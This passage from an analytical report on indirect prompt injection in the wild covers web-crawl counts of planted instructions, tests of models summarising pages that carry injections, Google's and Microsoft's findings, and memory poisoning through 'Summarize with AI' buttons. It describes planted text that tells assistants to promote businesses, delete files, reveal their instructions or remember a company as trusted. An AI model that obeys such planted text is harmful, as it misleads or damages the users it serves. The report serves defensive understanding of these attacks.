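Far fewer cases resemble the attacks on Gemini and Copilot. There were 1,521 attempts to improve the reputation of a product, website or person, for example by demanding a positive review. Another 157 cases contained commands such as deleting files or database tables. Only 13 were attempts to extract information, nine for the developer's instructions to the model and four for secrets.

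The researchers tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with the pages supplied in four formats. The injections succeeded in 81 tests, or 1.6%. Commercial models with undisclosed sizes followed the planted text in 5 of 800 tests. Small models did so in 8% of tests when they received the page as plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was hidden from human readers. This may matter for assistants that run small models on the phone.

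These tests measured only whether the planted text changed the model's answer. The models had no tools, so they could not leak data or switch on devices. The rate was low partly because much of the text people had posted was a single crude sentence. Researchers who adapted their text to a phone agent succeeded far more often.

Google's findings were similar. It found pranks that changed an assistant's tone, requests to promote a business, and a page that sent AI visitors to another that never finished loading. It saw only a few attempts to steal data, and its example came from a website author running an experiment. Some sites contained commands to delete all the files on the reader's computer, though Google thought these were unlikely to work. It concluded that attackers were not yet using published research methods at scale.

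The 32% rise is hard to interpret without a starting number, since it could mean a few dozen extra pages or many thousands. Google expects attacks to become more common and sophisticated because assistants can now do more and attackers can automate their work. The forecast is reasonable, but four months of data on a small category are weak support for it.

Press reports made the findings sound more alarming. AI News (2026) wrote that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents, though Google's post doesn't identify any hijacked agents. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered Google's post alongside a report from Forcepoint, a company that sells security products. Khodayari and colleagues cite another report, by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which describes disguised injections in its internet traffic data. They note that neither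 Google nor Palo Alto Networks estimated how common injections are on the public web.

### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft found that on some sites, the request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant obeyed, it could favour that company in later conversations. This technique, called memory poisoning, needs only one click from the visitor.

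The planted text enters the assistant where the user normally types, so labeling outside content as untrusted would not help. The user sends the instruction without knowing what it contains, so strictly speaking this is not indirect prompt injection, in which the assistant finds the instruction in something it reads for the user.

All 31 companies were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and legal services, and Microsoft found no criminals among them. Their motive was advertising. Free tools for adding such buttons were already available, marketed as a way to get AI assistants to cite a website more often.

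Microsoft demonstrated the method with an invented website, which then appeared in an assistant's saved memories. It did not report how many of the 50 real prompts changed an assistant's memories, or identify anyone who had received a biased recommendation. Its examples of serious harm, such as a company choosing the wrong supplier or losing its savings on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. Microsoft also said Copilot no longer showed some of the behaviour people had reported.

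The OECD incident monitor's entry on this case, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), says that over 50 companies were implicated, but Microsoft had counted 50 prompts from 31 companies. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and the page says that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Anyone counting incidents from such a database would need to check each one against its source.

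### "Theoretical" or practical

In its reply to the Gemini study, Google called the techniques "theoretical", while the study's title calls them "practical and dangerous". Google's reply was also inconsistent with its own language less than two weeks earlier, when Google (2025) described indirect prompt injection as "subtle yet potentially potent" and said that it demanded immediate attention. The full reply says that the research "demonstrated theoretical scenarios", which is close to a contradiction.

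Read most charitably, Google meant that nobody had used the techniques against a real victim. Nassi and colleagues accept that such attacks were rare, and they list "the minimal occurrences of such attacks in the wild" among the reasons the industry underestimates the risk. By "practical" they mean that someone with a laptop and ordinary computing skills could carry out the attack on the real product, and their experiments support that.

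The disagreement is about whether a company should wait for victims before it treats a flaw as serious. The researchers compare their work to the remote hacking of a Jeep in 2015, which was also a demonstration by researchers and changed how the car industry saw the security of connected cars. They have the better argument on this point, because Google sped up its defences after their report, before anyone was known to have been hurt. Their argument supports fixing flaws quickly, but it doesn't show that many people face an attack.

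Brodt and colleagues also argue that the threat is "not merely theoretical", based on 36 studies and real incidents. That total is a poor guide to how often criminals attack, because it counts a laboratory demonstration the same as a theft. Nassi co-wrote both this paper and the Gemini study, so the paper is not independent support for the study.

Google sells the assistant, and Yair works for SafeBreach, which sells security products, so both have an interest in the outcome. That doesn't make either of them wrong, but it is a reason to trust the experiments and the web counts more than either side's description of the risk.

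### Why few known incidents prove little

Few real attacks may be on record because few people have tried. Google suggests that attackers consider whether an attack is worth the effort, and that in the past these attacks seemed exotic and assistants did not reliably carry out harmful actions. Ordinary phishing still works and requires no knowledge of how an assistant behaves, so criminals who already make money from it have little reason to switch.

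The other explanation is that attacks happen and nobody notices them. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen a broken image at most, and a driver who heard a false message might have blamed a colleague for it. Logs may show the tool request but not the text that caused it.

The searches also covered places where the most dangerous text is unlikely to be. Common Crawl contains public pages and very little social media, and no archive of the web includes private mailboxes, calendars or phone notifications, where the attacks on Gemini and Copilot began. Microsoft examined email traffic, but for links to AI assistants, not for instructions in the messages themselves.

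Searches for known phrases can also miss attacks that don't use them. Aim's email to Copilot never mentioned AI, and Miggo's calendar invitation asked for things a user might ask for, so neither would have needed the stock phrases that the web searches looked for. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound, and add that a website could show planted text only to AI visitors and hide it from the archive.

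These gaps make it impossible to turn the study's scores into a probability for an ordinary user. The public evidence is consistent with a low rate of attacks on personal assistants, or with a somewhat higher rate that mostly goes unseen. A large wave of thefts would be harder to miss, because some victims would probably notice money or accounts disappearing and investigators would eventually find the same planted text in many mailboxes. An attack by a former partner on one person's calendar would leave no such pattern, so the general rarity of attacks is less reassuring to someone who fears a particular person.
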